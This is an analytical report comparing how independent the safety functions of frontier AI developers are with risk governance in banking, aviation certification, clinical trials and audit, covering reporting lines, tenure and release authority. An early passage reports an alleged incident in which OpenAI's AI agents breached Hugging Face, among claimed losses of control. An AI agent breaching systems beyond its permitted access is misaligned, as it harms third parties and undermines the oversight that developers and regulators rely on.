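# How independent are AI developers' safety functions? A comparison with banking, aviation, clinical trials and financial audit

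## What independence means and how AI developers organise safety decisions

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has a safety function, meaning the staff who assess and limit the risks of its models. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and advise on whether the company can release it. The company that pays their salaries earns its money by releasing models.

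Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, observed that this leaves safety verification largely to the developers themselves, or to evaluators they contract to test finished products, and that competition rewards speed over thorough safety work. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). He also alleged 80 incidents of lost control, including one that summer in which OpenAI's own AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The conflict of interest exists whether or not these allegations are proven, because developers employ or contract the people who verify their safety.

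Banks, aircraft manufacturers, drug companies and auditors have faced the same conflict for much longer, and regulators have made them partly separate the people who judge a risk from those who profit from taking it. Comparing AI developers with them requires a definition of independence precise enough to check.

### The elements of independence

It helps to treat independence as several properties, because an organisation can grant some without the others. The reporting line determines who appoints, directs, pays and can dismiss the person who judges the risk. Authority to stop means holding a veto, which can block a decision without anyone else's agreement; many safety officials can only advise or delay. Control of evidence covers who runs the tests, who sees the results first and who chooses what the decision-makers read. Control of resources covers money, staff and, in AI, computing power,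 and whether management can take them away. Outside review means someone beyond the company's hierarchy examines the work. Confidential reporting means an employee who thinks the process has gone wrong can tell someone with the power to act, and keep their job.

Public agencies have long had several of these properties. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) uses the US Federal Reserve as its model. The Fed's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on the securities it holds rather than with money from Congress. Caputo proposed similar protections for safety teams inside AI developers, but acknowledged that they would create more friction for executives and use resources that could have gone into useful products. He also noted that American courts have been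 turning against independent agencies on much the same grounds.

In his reading of OpenAI's rules as they stood in October 2024, the board could overrule the chief executive on safety, but it depended for its information on groups whose members the chief executive's office had picked. This shows how a lack of one element of independence, control of the evidence, can undermine another, authority.

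Outside review can fall short in a similar way. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, which are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, records and staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people beyond the approved list. Although the assessors work for other employers, OpenAI still has a large say in what they learn.

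### What independence is not

Expertise is different from independence. The engineers who trained a model usually know its weak points better than any outsider, but they have also spent months working towards its launch. A retired judge with a guaranteed term and no shares in the developer would be free to object but unable to tell whether the biology tests were any good.

Good faith is also not the same as independence. A head of safety may sincerely want to prevent harm and still soften a memo, without fully realising it, because its reader sets her budget for next year. Rules on independence exist because even honest people under pressure tend to interpret ambiguous results in the way that is convenient.

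Transparency is the easiest of the three to confuse with independence. A note in Anthropic's public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) shows the difference. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The disclosure was candid, and the judgment about the three-day delay is probably right, but Anthropic assessed its own missed deadline and set the new one itself.

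### Formal and effective independence

Formal independence is independence as written in rules, charters and organisation charts. Effective independence is a safety function's demonstrated ability to change decisions the business wants to take.

The best-known example in AI of a gap between formal and actual power is OpenAI in November 2023. The company's nonprofit board, which oversaw the business to protect its mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days, Altman had returned and the board was being replaced. According to Caputo, the directors who eventually took over seemed less worried about catastrophic harm. Dismissing the chief executive is one of the strongest formal powers a board can have, but this board could not make the dismissal last.

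Effective independence is harder to observe than written protections because it shows only when the safety function and the business disagree. A safety team that has never blocked a launch may be weak, or it may resolve its objections before a formal decision. If the chief executive halts a launch on his own initiative, that is evidence of his caution but little evidence of the safety team's independence. Written protections are still worth examining because anyone can read them before a crisis shows whether the safety function is independent in practice.

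### The three lines model

Companies that separate taking risks from judging them often describe the arrangement with the three lines model. Operating teams are responsible for the risks they take, a separate risk function challenges those teams, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board.

A bank desk that trades corporate bonds might have a $10 million cap on its likely loss on a bad day. The traders choose what to buy and are responsible for staying under the cap. When they want a position that would breach it, the risk department calculates the possible loss using prices it has gathered itself, because it should not rely on the traders' own valuation. Disputes go to the chief risk officer, who heads the bank's risk function and whose post is subject to specific banking rules. Months later, internal auditors check whether the risk department received complete data, whether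 anyone reported the breaches, and how often managers approved exceptions with little scrutiny, but not whether the bonds were a good purchase.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace internal audit as a discipline to the 1930s and describe it as standard equipment in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Its direct line to the board is what lets it criticise executives. Applied to the release of an AI model, the division of labour looks like this:

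| Task | Bank trading desk | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Take and own the risk | Traders and the head of the desk | Research and product teams that train and ship the model |
| Challenge the risk-takers | Risk department under the chief risk officer | Evaluation team and internal advisory group |
| Check both and report to the board | Internal audit | Internal audit, where the developer has one |

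The comparison with banking is imperfect in some respects. A bond trader's limit is set in dollars, whereas an AI developer must decide whether a model has reached a level of ability that the company has described in words. When that decision depends on judgment, it matters more who makes it. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one such level, for models that automate AI research, had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

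Developers also have little of the outside assurance shown in the bottom row of the table. They commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provides assurance about company-wide governance or about whether a developer follows its own safety policy.

### Safety frameworks

That policy is the developer's safety framework, a published document that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compared them clause by clause. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California law now requires large developers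 to write, publish and follow one.

The five developers have built theirs differently:

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and calls for safeguards before release at High and already during development at Critical.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July 2026, centres on published safety goals and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risk from its models and explains why it is going ahead.
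- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through misuse, through automated AI research or through misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend).
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework asks whether a model would uniquely enable a cyber, chemical or biological catastrophe, and commits Meta to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk.
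- xAI's Risk Management Framework covers malicious use and loss of control, leans on numerical benchmark scores, and is the only one of the five without conditions for halting development.

The last three descriptions follow the versions in force when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* appeared. OpenAI's document, dated April 2025, is also due to change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

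OpenAI's two frameworks set very different thresholds for serious harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It refers readers to the older *Preparedness Framework* for who decides about releases.

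### From a trained model to a release

A release decision at a frontier developer usually passes through four hands. OpenAI has set out its own version in the *Preparedness Framework*:

1. An evaluation team tests the model. Automated tests, quick enough to repeat for every release, come first, and slower studies, some with human experts, help to check them. The results go into one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards.
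2. An internal advisory group reads the reports. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose further measures or a different form of release.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, takes the decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
4. A board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse what management has decided.

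The evaluators and the advisory group both work below the executive who decides. The directors, who come last in this sequence, are the only people in it who formally rank above the chief executive. OpenAI also wants the advisory group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. That is reasonable to ask of colleagues, but it means the group already weighs disruption to the business, a concern that the trading desk would be expected to raise at a bank.

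The group oversees both the design of the framework and the company's adherence to it, whereas in a bank, internal audit would check adherence.

Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the framework. The company committed to maintaining this post in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025. The Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above the company, and its members have no financial interest in Anthropic. Since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the Trust and the board must also give their approval when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

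"Release" is a simplification. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. A model can cause harm well before customers have access to it, and Kierans and colleagues warned that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators cannot observe them. A decision process that begins only when a launch date approaches would miss this period of internal use.

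### Four industries for comparison

Scholars disagree about how much AI governance can borrow from older industries. Kierans and colleagues describe one camp that would apply existing corporate controls with minor changes, and another that would adopt the engineering methods of aviation and medical devices but add continuous monitoring after deployment. They side with those who would choose a different tool for each kind of harm. This selective approach also suits independence, because each of the four industries below offers lessons about different elements of it.

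In banking, a risk department judges how much the bank can afford to lose on its loans and trades, and government supervisors oversee its work. In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, large banks lost far more than their managers had planned for, which led regulators to write much stricter rules for risk management.

Aircraft certification determines whether a design is safe to fly. In the United States, the aviation regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff make many of the findings, an arrangement known as delegated certification. Congress tightened this arrangement in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

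In many large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee from outside the sponsor reviews results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene-therapy experiment whose lead researcher held a stake in a company with an interest in the work. American health authorities responded by demanding closer monitoring of trials.

Financial auditors judge whether a company's accounts fairly represent its finances, and the company they examine pays them. The current American rules date from 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. The audit firm Arthur Andersen had approved false accounts at both companies.

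## Reporting lines and job security: bank chief risk officers and heads of AI safety

A bank's chief risk officer and an AI developer's head of safety do similar work, but their job security differs a good deal. Both judge dangers that colleagues create while earning revenue, and their objections can cost the company money. Since the financial crisis, banking regulators have written rules about who appoints chief risk officers, hears their warnings, sets their pay and can dismiss them. AI developers mostly leave these matters to their own management.

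### What banking rules require

The broadest guidance is the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). The Committee is a forum of central banks and bank supervisors, and each country decides how to apply its guidance. In February 2026 the Basel Committee published a draft consolidation of its guidelines, with a chapter on *Corporate governance* (2026) that restates the 2015 principles. A large bank's chief risk officer should have the seniority, skills and authority to oversee its risks, and four conditions protect her position:

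- She reports directly to the board or its risk committee, has unrestricted access to them, and can meet them without executive directors in the room.
- She holds no other senior post, and neither manages nor has financial responsibility for any part of the bank that earns revenue.
- The board or its risk committee approves her appointment, her dismissal and any other change to her position. It also reviews her performance and approves her pay and budget.
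- If the bank removes her, it announces this publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor.

A chief executive who dislikes a chief risk officer's warnings about property loans can put pressure on her without firing her. He could promote her to run a branch abroad, cut her team of analysts, or tie her bonus to loan growth. The Basel conditions cover most of these moves. The board must approve a transfer as well as a dismissal, and it reviews the risk department's budget and its head's pay. Smaller banks may combine the chief risk officer's post with another if they cannot avoid it and the two jobs are compatible.

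Reporting to a board also depends on routine contact. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* describes a risk executive who sent the board's risk committee a monthly dashboard of key measures, attended its meetings and spoke to his main contact there about every two weeks. Directors would probably notice if such frequent contact stopped.

American law gives less protection against dismissal. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), part of Regulation YY, requires bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The officer's pay and other incentives must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. The committee must meet and receive the officer's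 reports at least quarterly. Its chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years or be an immediate family member of a recent executive officer. The section has no rule on who can dismiss the chief risk officer. A chief executive who wanted to do so would face a committee familiar with the officer's work, but this regulation would not require the committee's vote.

Under Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory function, meaning the part of the bank's leadership that oversees executives. The head of risk management must also be an independent senior manager with direct access to the board when she needs it.

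Luxembourg's national regulator fined RBC Investor Services €120,000 for dismissing its chief risk officer without the board's prior approval, according to the news outlet Delano. The fine is small for a bank. But the regulator's statement concerned only the missing approval, so a risk officer in this position would not have to prove that her employer dismissed her for giving unwelcome advice, which would be much harder.

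Some countries have gone beyond the EU rule. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Independent Risk Management Function and Chief Risk Officer* (2018) made the public disclosure recommended by Basel mandatory. CAalley's *RBI consolidates governance norms for risk, compliance and audit functions* (2026) reported that India's central bank will ordinarily require fixed terms for chief risk officers from January 2027. A fixed term means the officer need not worry about renewal for a known period, although the protection depends on how easily the bank can end the term early.

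### American standards under revision

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has stricter standards than the Federal Reserve. Its heightened standards, adopted in 2014, call for the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and annual pay of a bank's chief risk executive. They also bar executives of front-line units, such as lending or trading businesses, from overseeing an independent risk management unit.

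| Question | Basel Committee | Federal Reserve | EU directive | OCC heightened standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To whom does the risk officer have a direct line? | Board or its risk committee | Risk committee and chief executive | Board, when necessary | Board and its committees |
| Who approves her removal? | Board or its risk committee | Not covered | Board in its supervisory function | Board or its risk committee |
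| What protects her pay? | Board or committee approval | Must be consistent with objective risk assessment | Covered in a separate article | Board or committee approval |
| Must the bank announce her removal? | Yes | Not covered | Not covered in Article 76 | Not covered |

The requirements in the last column may soon apply to far fewer banks. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold at which the standards normally apply from $50 billion to $700 billion. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the OCC criticised the standards' "extreme prescriptiveness" and argued that only the largest and most complex banks might justify the burden. Banks below the threshold could design their own risk arrangements, but the OCC could still apply the standards to those with unusually complex or risky operations.

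According to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*, the proposal would reduce the number of organisations covered from 31 to five. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) reported a reduction from 38 banks to eight. The counts may differ because one organisation can own several banks. The OCC also asked whether to give banks more freedom in dividing work between front-line units, risk managers and internal auditors. Comments closed on 2 March 2026. The OCC does not appear to have issued a final version, so the $50 billion threshold seems to remain in force. According to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, Regulation YY could still apply to many of the excluded banks' parent companies even if the OCC adopts the change.

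A second change affects enforcement. Under a rule in force from 2 November 2026, examiners at two of the three main federal banking agencies may demand corrective action only for a breach of the law or a practice that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm (Mondaq, *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”*, 2026). Examiners might now give only informal feedback on a flawed reporting line that has not yet cost the bank money.

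American regulators are therefore loosening some of these protections while critics of AI developers point to banking as a model. But the OCC objects mainly to the rules' detail and cost, and its many examples include how internal auditors document their work and what a chief executive puts in a strategic plan. Requiring board approval to remove one official costs little by comparison, and an AI developer could adopt that rule without the rest.

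### Evidence from the banks

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether American bank holding companies with stronger risk functions took fewer dangerous risks. They built a risk management index from information that companies had disclosed. Four of its components concerned the chief risk officer:

- whether the company had one;
- whether she was an executive officer;
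- whether she was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how her total pay compared with the chief executive's.

The other two were whether the independent directors on the board's risk committee included someone with banking experience, and whether the committee met more often than was typical. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights each item by how strongly it varies with the others. A bank scored highly if it had a senior, well-paid risk officer and an active, experienced committee.

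Banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. They also had fewer loans in default and better operating and stock market performance. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

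This pattern does not prove that the risk officers were responsible. A cautious board might both hire a powerful risk officer and turn down dubious mortgages, in which case the bank's caution would explain both. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent differences in culture but not of changes in culture. If new directors arrived in 2004 and, in the same year, promoted the risk officer and cut back mortgage lending, the promotion would still look effective in the data.

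The index includes rank and pay, which indicate an officer's influence in the company, but none of its six items covers who can dismiss her. The study is therefore better evidence for giving a head of safety high standing than for protecting her from removal.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, examines reporting lines more directly. It compared American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board with banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks with a direct line to the board had better stock returns and a higher return on equity during the crisis. More familiar measures of good governance had little relationship with performance, and some were associated with worse results. The comparison has the same weakness as the first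 study, because a board that wants to hear directly from its risk officer may already be unusually careful.

Both studies used outcomes that matter to a bank's owners, which makes them hard to apply to AI. Shareholders bear much of the loss when loans go bad, but most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would have no stake in the developer, so preventing such an attack might not raise its share price. There are also too few frontier developers, and too few recorded disasters, to repeat the comparison in AI. The bank studies make it reasonable to expect some benefit from a direct line to the board, but the size of that benefit in AI is unknown. Even in banking, having a chief risk officer was not always enough, and some banks failed after executives overruled theirs.

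### OpenAI

OpenAI reorganised its safety function twice in the summer of 2026. In July Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left as the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described these changes, citing Wired, and noted that OpenAI had already placed safety under a research lead once in the previous two years. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

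This arrangement would fall short of the Basel guidance whether Glaese or Jain is treated as the equivalent of a chief risk officer. Glaese has a second job in research, the activity that creates the risk. Jain reports directly to an executive with research responsibilities, and her line to the board is at best indirect.

The second reorganisation is disputed. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denied the report, but the Financial Times did not withdraw it. A spokesperson for OpenAI told The Next Web that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model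 risks*, 2026).

The disagreement has limited bearing on independence. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. In its statement, OpenAI also disclosed for the first time that these staff report to Jain. The reporting line above her is the same in both accounts, so even a single Preparedness team under Jain would answer to an executive responsible for research.

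The post of head of preparedness shows more clearly how little protection OpenAI's safety leaders have had. The newsletter Obsolete traced the post's early history in April 2025. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then stepped down in early 2025 to become what he called an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. OpenAI told the newsletter that it had by then spread preparedness work across several teams. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness, but he moved after only about five months to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

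None of the three appears to have held the post for a full year. All three stayed at OpenAI when they left the post, and there may have been good reasons for each change. Candela's announcement described his move as a return to hands-on work that he had missed. But a rule that covered only dismissal would not have applied to any of these departures, which is why Basel's requirement for board approval of "other changes" is useful. OpenAI may have consulted its directors informally, but Obsolete found that it did not publicly announce Mądry's or Candela's move. Candela disclosed his own on LinkedIn about three weeks after it happened.

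A former senior employee, speaking anonymously, told the newsletter that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. OpenAI would presumably reject this judgment. If it is even partly right, his unannounced transfer removed most of the safety function's influence over the company.

In early 2025 OpenAI consolidated safety governance under its internal Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. The group's leaders serve one-year terms in rotation, which OpenAI said would combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation can stop a chair from becoming too comfortable with the teams she reviews, but a chair who will need another job in the company within a year has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives who could offer her one. Banks also rotate staff between risk and business jobs. The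 Basel Committee sees benefits in this but advises that nobody in a risk role should oversee activities they were previously responsible for.

OpenAI does better on the independence of its board committee. Altman was an original member of the Safety and Security Committee, alongside several of the company's technical leaders. He left it in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and member of OpenAI's board, became its chair. Having an academic as chair is much closer to what the Federal Reserve expects of a bank's risk committee. OpenAI could also give the committee a vote on the appointment, transfer and removal of the head of safety, but its public statements on the 2026 changes mention no such power.

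### Anthropic

Among the five developers, the closest counterpart to a bank's chief risk officer is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's May 2025 policy, the officer's duties included monitoring whether Anthropic allocated enough resources to its safety framework, receiving reports that the company had broken the policy, and promptly notifying the board of any breach that posed a material risk.

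The same policy did not specify who appoints, supervises or pays the officer, or who can remove them. The board could presumably remove any senior official. That power is different from the protection given to a European bank's head of risk, whom executives cannot remove without the board.

Anthropic has given the post of responsible scaling officer to two of its co-founders. In October 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, who is also its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish. Such an appointment would score well on Ellul and Yerramilli's measures, because a co-founder has influence over colleagues and is probably difficult to sideline. It would do badly on the Basel condition against holding two senior posts. A chief science officer helps to direct the research that produces more capable models, and a co-founder is likely to own a valuable stake in their success.

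A risk officer's standing within the company and separation from its commercial interests conflict. If Anthropic hired a full-time risk officer from outside, with no shares and no other duties, researchers might ignore her. Anthropic instead chose Kaplan, a co-founder, who had standing but not separation. A co-founder's objections are much harder to ignore, but he has more to lose by raising them. Banks try to give the officer both standing and separation through high rank, direct access to the board and no commercial duties.

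One possible remedy is for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the appointment and removal of the Responsible Scaling Officer, as it already does the company's choice of outside reviewers. This would give the decision to people who do not profit from a release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that could review the company's response to a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind has said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, and that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council. The Basel Committee specifically advises banks not to appoint their chief operating officer as chief risk officer. A committee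 is harder to silence by reassigning one person, because several people share responsibility, but this also makes it harder to tell who was responsible if the committee approved something it should have stopped. The framework did not specify who appoints or removes the councils' leaders.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, left decisions about high-risk models to company leaders and did not create a separate risk officer with protected tenure.

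xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 described a plan to designate "risk owners" for particular dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. This is a sensible way to make sure that somebody is working on each problem. In the three lines model, however, owning a risk is the job of the operating teams, and the second line exists to challenge the owners. The document did not establish who would do that, or what would protect them if they did.

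A bank in Bahrain must tell the public when it removes its chief risk officer, so outsiders at least know about the removal and can ask questions. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI created no comparable duty, though all three companies may have internal rules on reporting lines and job security that go further than their frameworks.

### The argument for integration

There is a serious case for the arrangement that Chen announced at OpenAI, because safety staff who work inside research hear about plans earlier, when the plans are easier to change. For example, a biologist on the safety staff who sits with the team preparing a new model might learn in March that its training data will include thousands of papers on how viruses spread, and persuade the team to leave out the most dangerous ones. If she worked in a separate department and first saw the model in June, she could only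 test what it had already learned and propose restrictions on its use.

The Next Web made a related point about the Preparedness team: colleagues can send warnings to a central risk department and then forget about them, and the people writing assessments may not know the model as well as its developers do. Placing biological and cyber specialists with the engineers addresses both problems, and security departments at other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI also slowed work on its next model in August, soon after the reorganisation, because of the model's cyber capabilities. The new structure evidently did not prevent the company from slowing down, although it had not disclosed who made that decision.

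Banks faced a similar choice and separated working closely with the business from reporting to it, which the integration argument tends to combine. The Basel Committee observes that risk managers commonly work closely with business units, and expects them to have access to every business line that could create a material risk. A risk analyst can sit a few metres from the traders, hear about a position before they take it and suggest a safer one. But risk management must remain independent of the business and take no part in generating revenue. The head of trading does not decide the analyst's promotion and, under the OCC's heightened standards, cannot oversee the analyst's department.

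Two weeks before a launch, a biologist at an AI developer might get ambiguous test results suggesting that the finished model could help a novice make a pathogen. If the executive who wants to launch it also decides her bonus, she has a reason to call the results inconclusive and leave the matter there. If she reports to a head of safety whom only the board can remove, it is safer for her to recommend a delay, even if she sits at the same desk.

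Early involvement can also leave risk and safety staff judging decisions they helped to make. Some chief risk officers sit on the committee that approves a bank's loans. The Basel Committee notes that this gives them useful information, but that they may later have to criticise a loan they helped to approve. Similarly, if the biologist had persuaded the research team that removing certain papers would make the model safe enough, she would not be the ideal person to judge in June whether it had worked.

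AI developers have an additional reason to distinguish between these tasks. Much of what they call safety work is building things: training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its data or designing rewards for good behaviour. This work has to happen alongside research, and giving it to a remote department would probably make the models less safe. The task that needs a separate reporting line is deciding whether the result is good enough. Heidecke's responsibilities at OpenAI covered both, from methods for shaping models' behaviour to evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

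The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 and signed by OpenAI, requires developers to allocate responsibility for managing the most serious risks. One way to meet this requirement is to have an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who monitors how the company handles those risks and has no responsibility for research or product development. OpenAI could meet it with someone other than Glaese, so her title alone does not put the company in breach. But the code shows that European regulators consider the bank model workable for AI developers.

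Separation has drawbacks in a field with few experts. A large bank can fill a risk department with people who understand lending. Far fewer people can assess whether an AI model is concealing what it can do, and many of them would rather work in a research team than an oversight department. Directors may also lack the knowledge to tell an excellent head of safety from a mediocre one, in which case their approval of her appointment would be weak evidence of her ability.

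Requiring directors to approve Jain's removal is more useful, even when they cannot judge her technical work. They can ask why management wants her to go, speak to her privately and find out whether she had recently objected to a release. OpenAI would not have to move its safety staff away from researchers. Jain could still work with Glaese every day, while the Safety and Security Committee decided whether she keeps her job and what she earns.

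## Authority to stop a release: aircraft certification and AI launch decisions

A head of safety whom only the board can dismiss is free to object to a launch, but the effect of her objection depends on her authority over the launch itself. Officials in different industries hold four kinds of power over a risky decision:

- An official who can advise gives an opinion, and the person in charge can go ahead regardless.
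- An official who can delay holds the decision up for a set period, or until someone answers her questions, but cannot stop it for good.
- An official with a veto can stop the decision without anyone else's agreement.
- An official who can withhold approval does not have to stop anything, because the decision cannot take effect until she consents.

An official whose approval is required can hold up a release while she is undecided, but an official with only a veto has to decide to stop it. Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on Friday, and worrying results from a cybersecurity test arrive on Thursday evening. A safety officer with a veto has one night to decide whether the results justify halting a product that the company has already announced, and the model goes out if she can't make up her mind. If the release needs her signature, it waits until she decides, which gives the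 product team a good reason to send her the results on Monday rather than Thursday.

A veto therefore places the burden of proof on the person who sees a danger, while an approval requirement places it on the person who wants to launch. Requiring approval delays safe products as well as dangerous ones, and an overcautious approver can hold up a safe product without ever explaining why. Commercial aviation has accepted these drawbacks for decades.

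### How an airliner gets its certificate

Boeing may design an airliner, build a prototype and fly it with its own test pilots. It cannot deliver one to an airline until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued a type certificate, which records that the design meets the agency's safety rules. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer applies. An application for a large airliner lasts five years, after which the design may have to meet newer rules.
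2. The FAA and the manufacturer settle which rules apply. If the design has a new kind of feature that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
3. They agree how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test, simulator session or flight test.
4. The manufacturer does this work and submits the results. For each rule, an FAA engineer or someone acting for the agency makes a finding of compliance.
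5. The FAA authorises official test flights to check the manufacturer's results. A separate FAA board evaluates how much training airline pilots will need.
6. The FAA issues the certificate once the findings are complete and it has found no feature that makes the design unsafe.

The FAA can block deliveries of a new aircraft model by withholding its certificate, without having to prove that the aircraft is dangerous or order the manufacturer to stop selling it. Boeing's 737 MAX 7 first flew in 2018 and still had no certificate at the end of 2025, partly because of a problem with its engine anti-ice system. Boeing could not deliver the aircraft during that time.

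### When the manufacturer's staff sign for the regulator

Congress lets the FAA delegate much of this work because the agency has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. For decades the FAA itself appointed individual engineers at manufacturers as its representatives. Since 2009 Boeing has instead worked under an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets the company run a unit that acts on the FAA's behalf. While developing the MAX, Boeing selected, managed and paid the unit's members.

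A member of this unit might check a stress calculation for a wing bracket and sign a form confirming that the bracket meets the relevant rule. The FAA accepts the signature as if one of its own engineers had signed. For routine parts, this saves a lot of time and probably loses little, since the engineer knows the bracket better than any FAA official does.

The Boeing unit that did certification work for the FAA had about 1,500 people during the 737 MAX's certification, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50. The FAA decides which findings to delegate. According to a 2020 review by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the agency initially delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing and had delegated nearly nine-tenths by November 2016. The law still required the FAA's approval, but that approval increasingly depended on the work of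 Boeing employees.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had begun selling a more fuel-efficient rival. The new aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In its final design, MCAS responded to a single sensor. In the fatal crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

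*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, September 2020) gives the fullest account of what the delegated staff knew. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the outcome as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of the result, but the committee's staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

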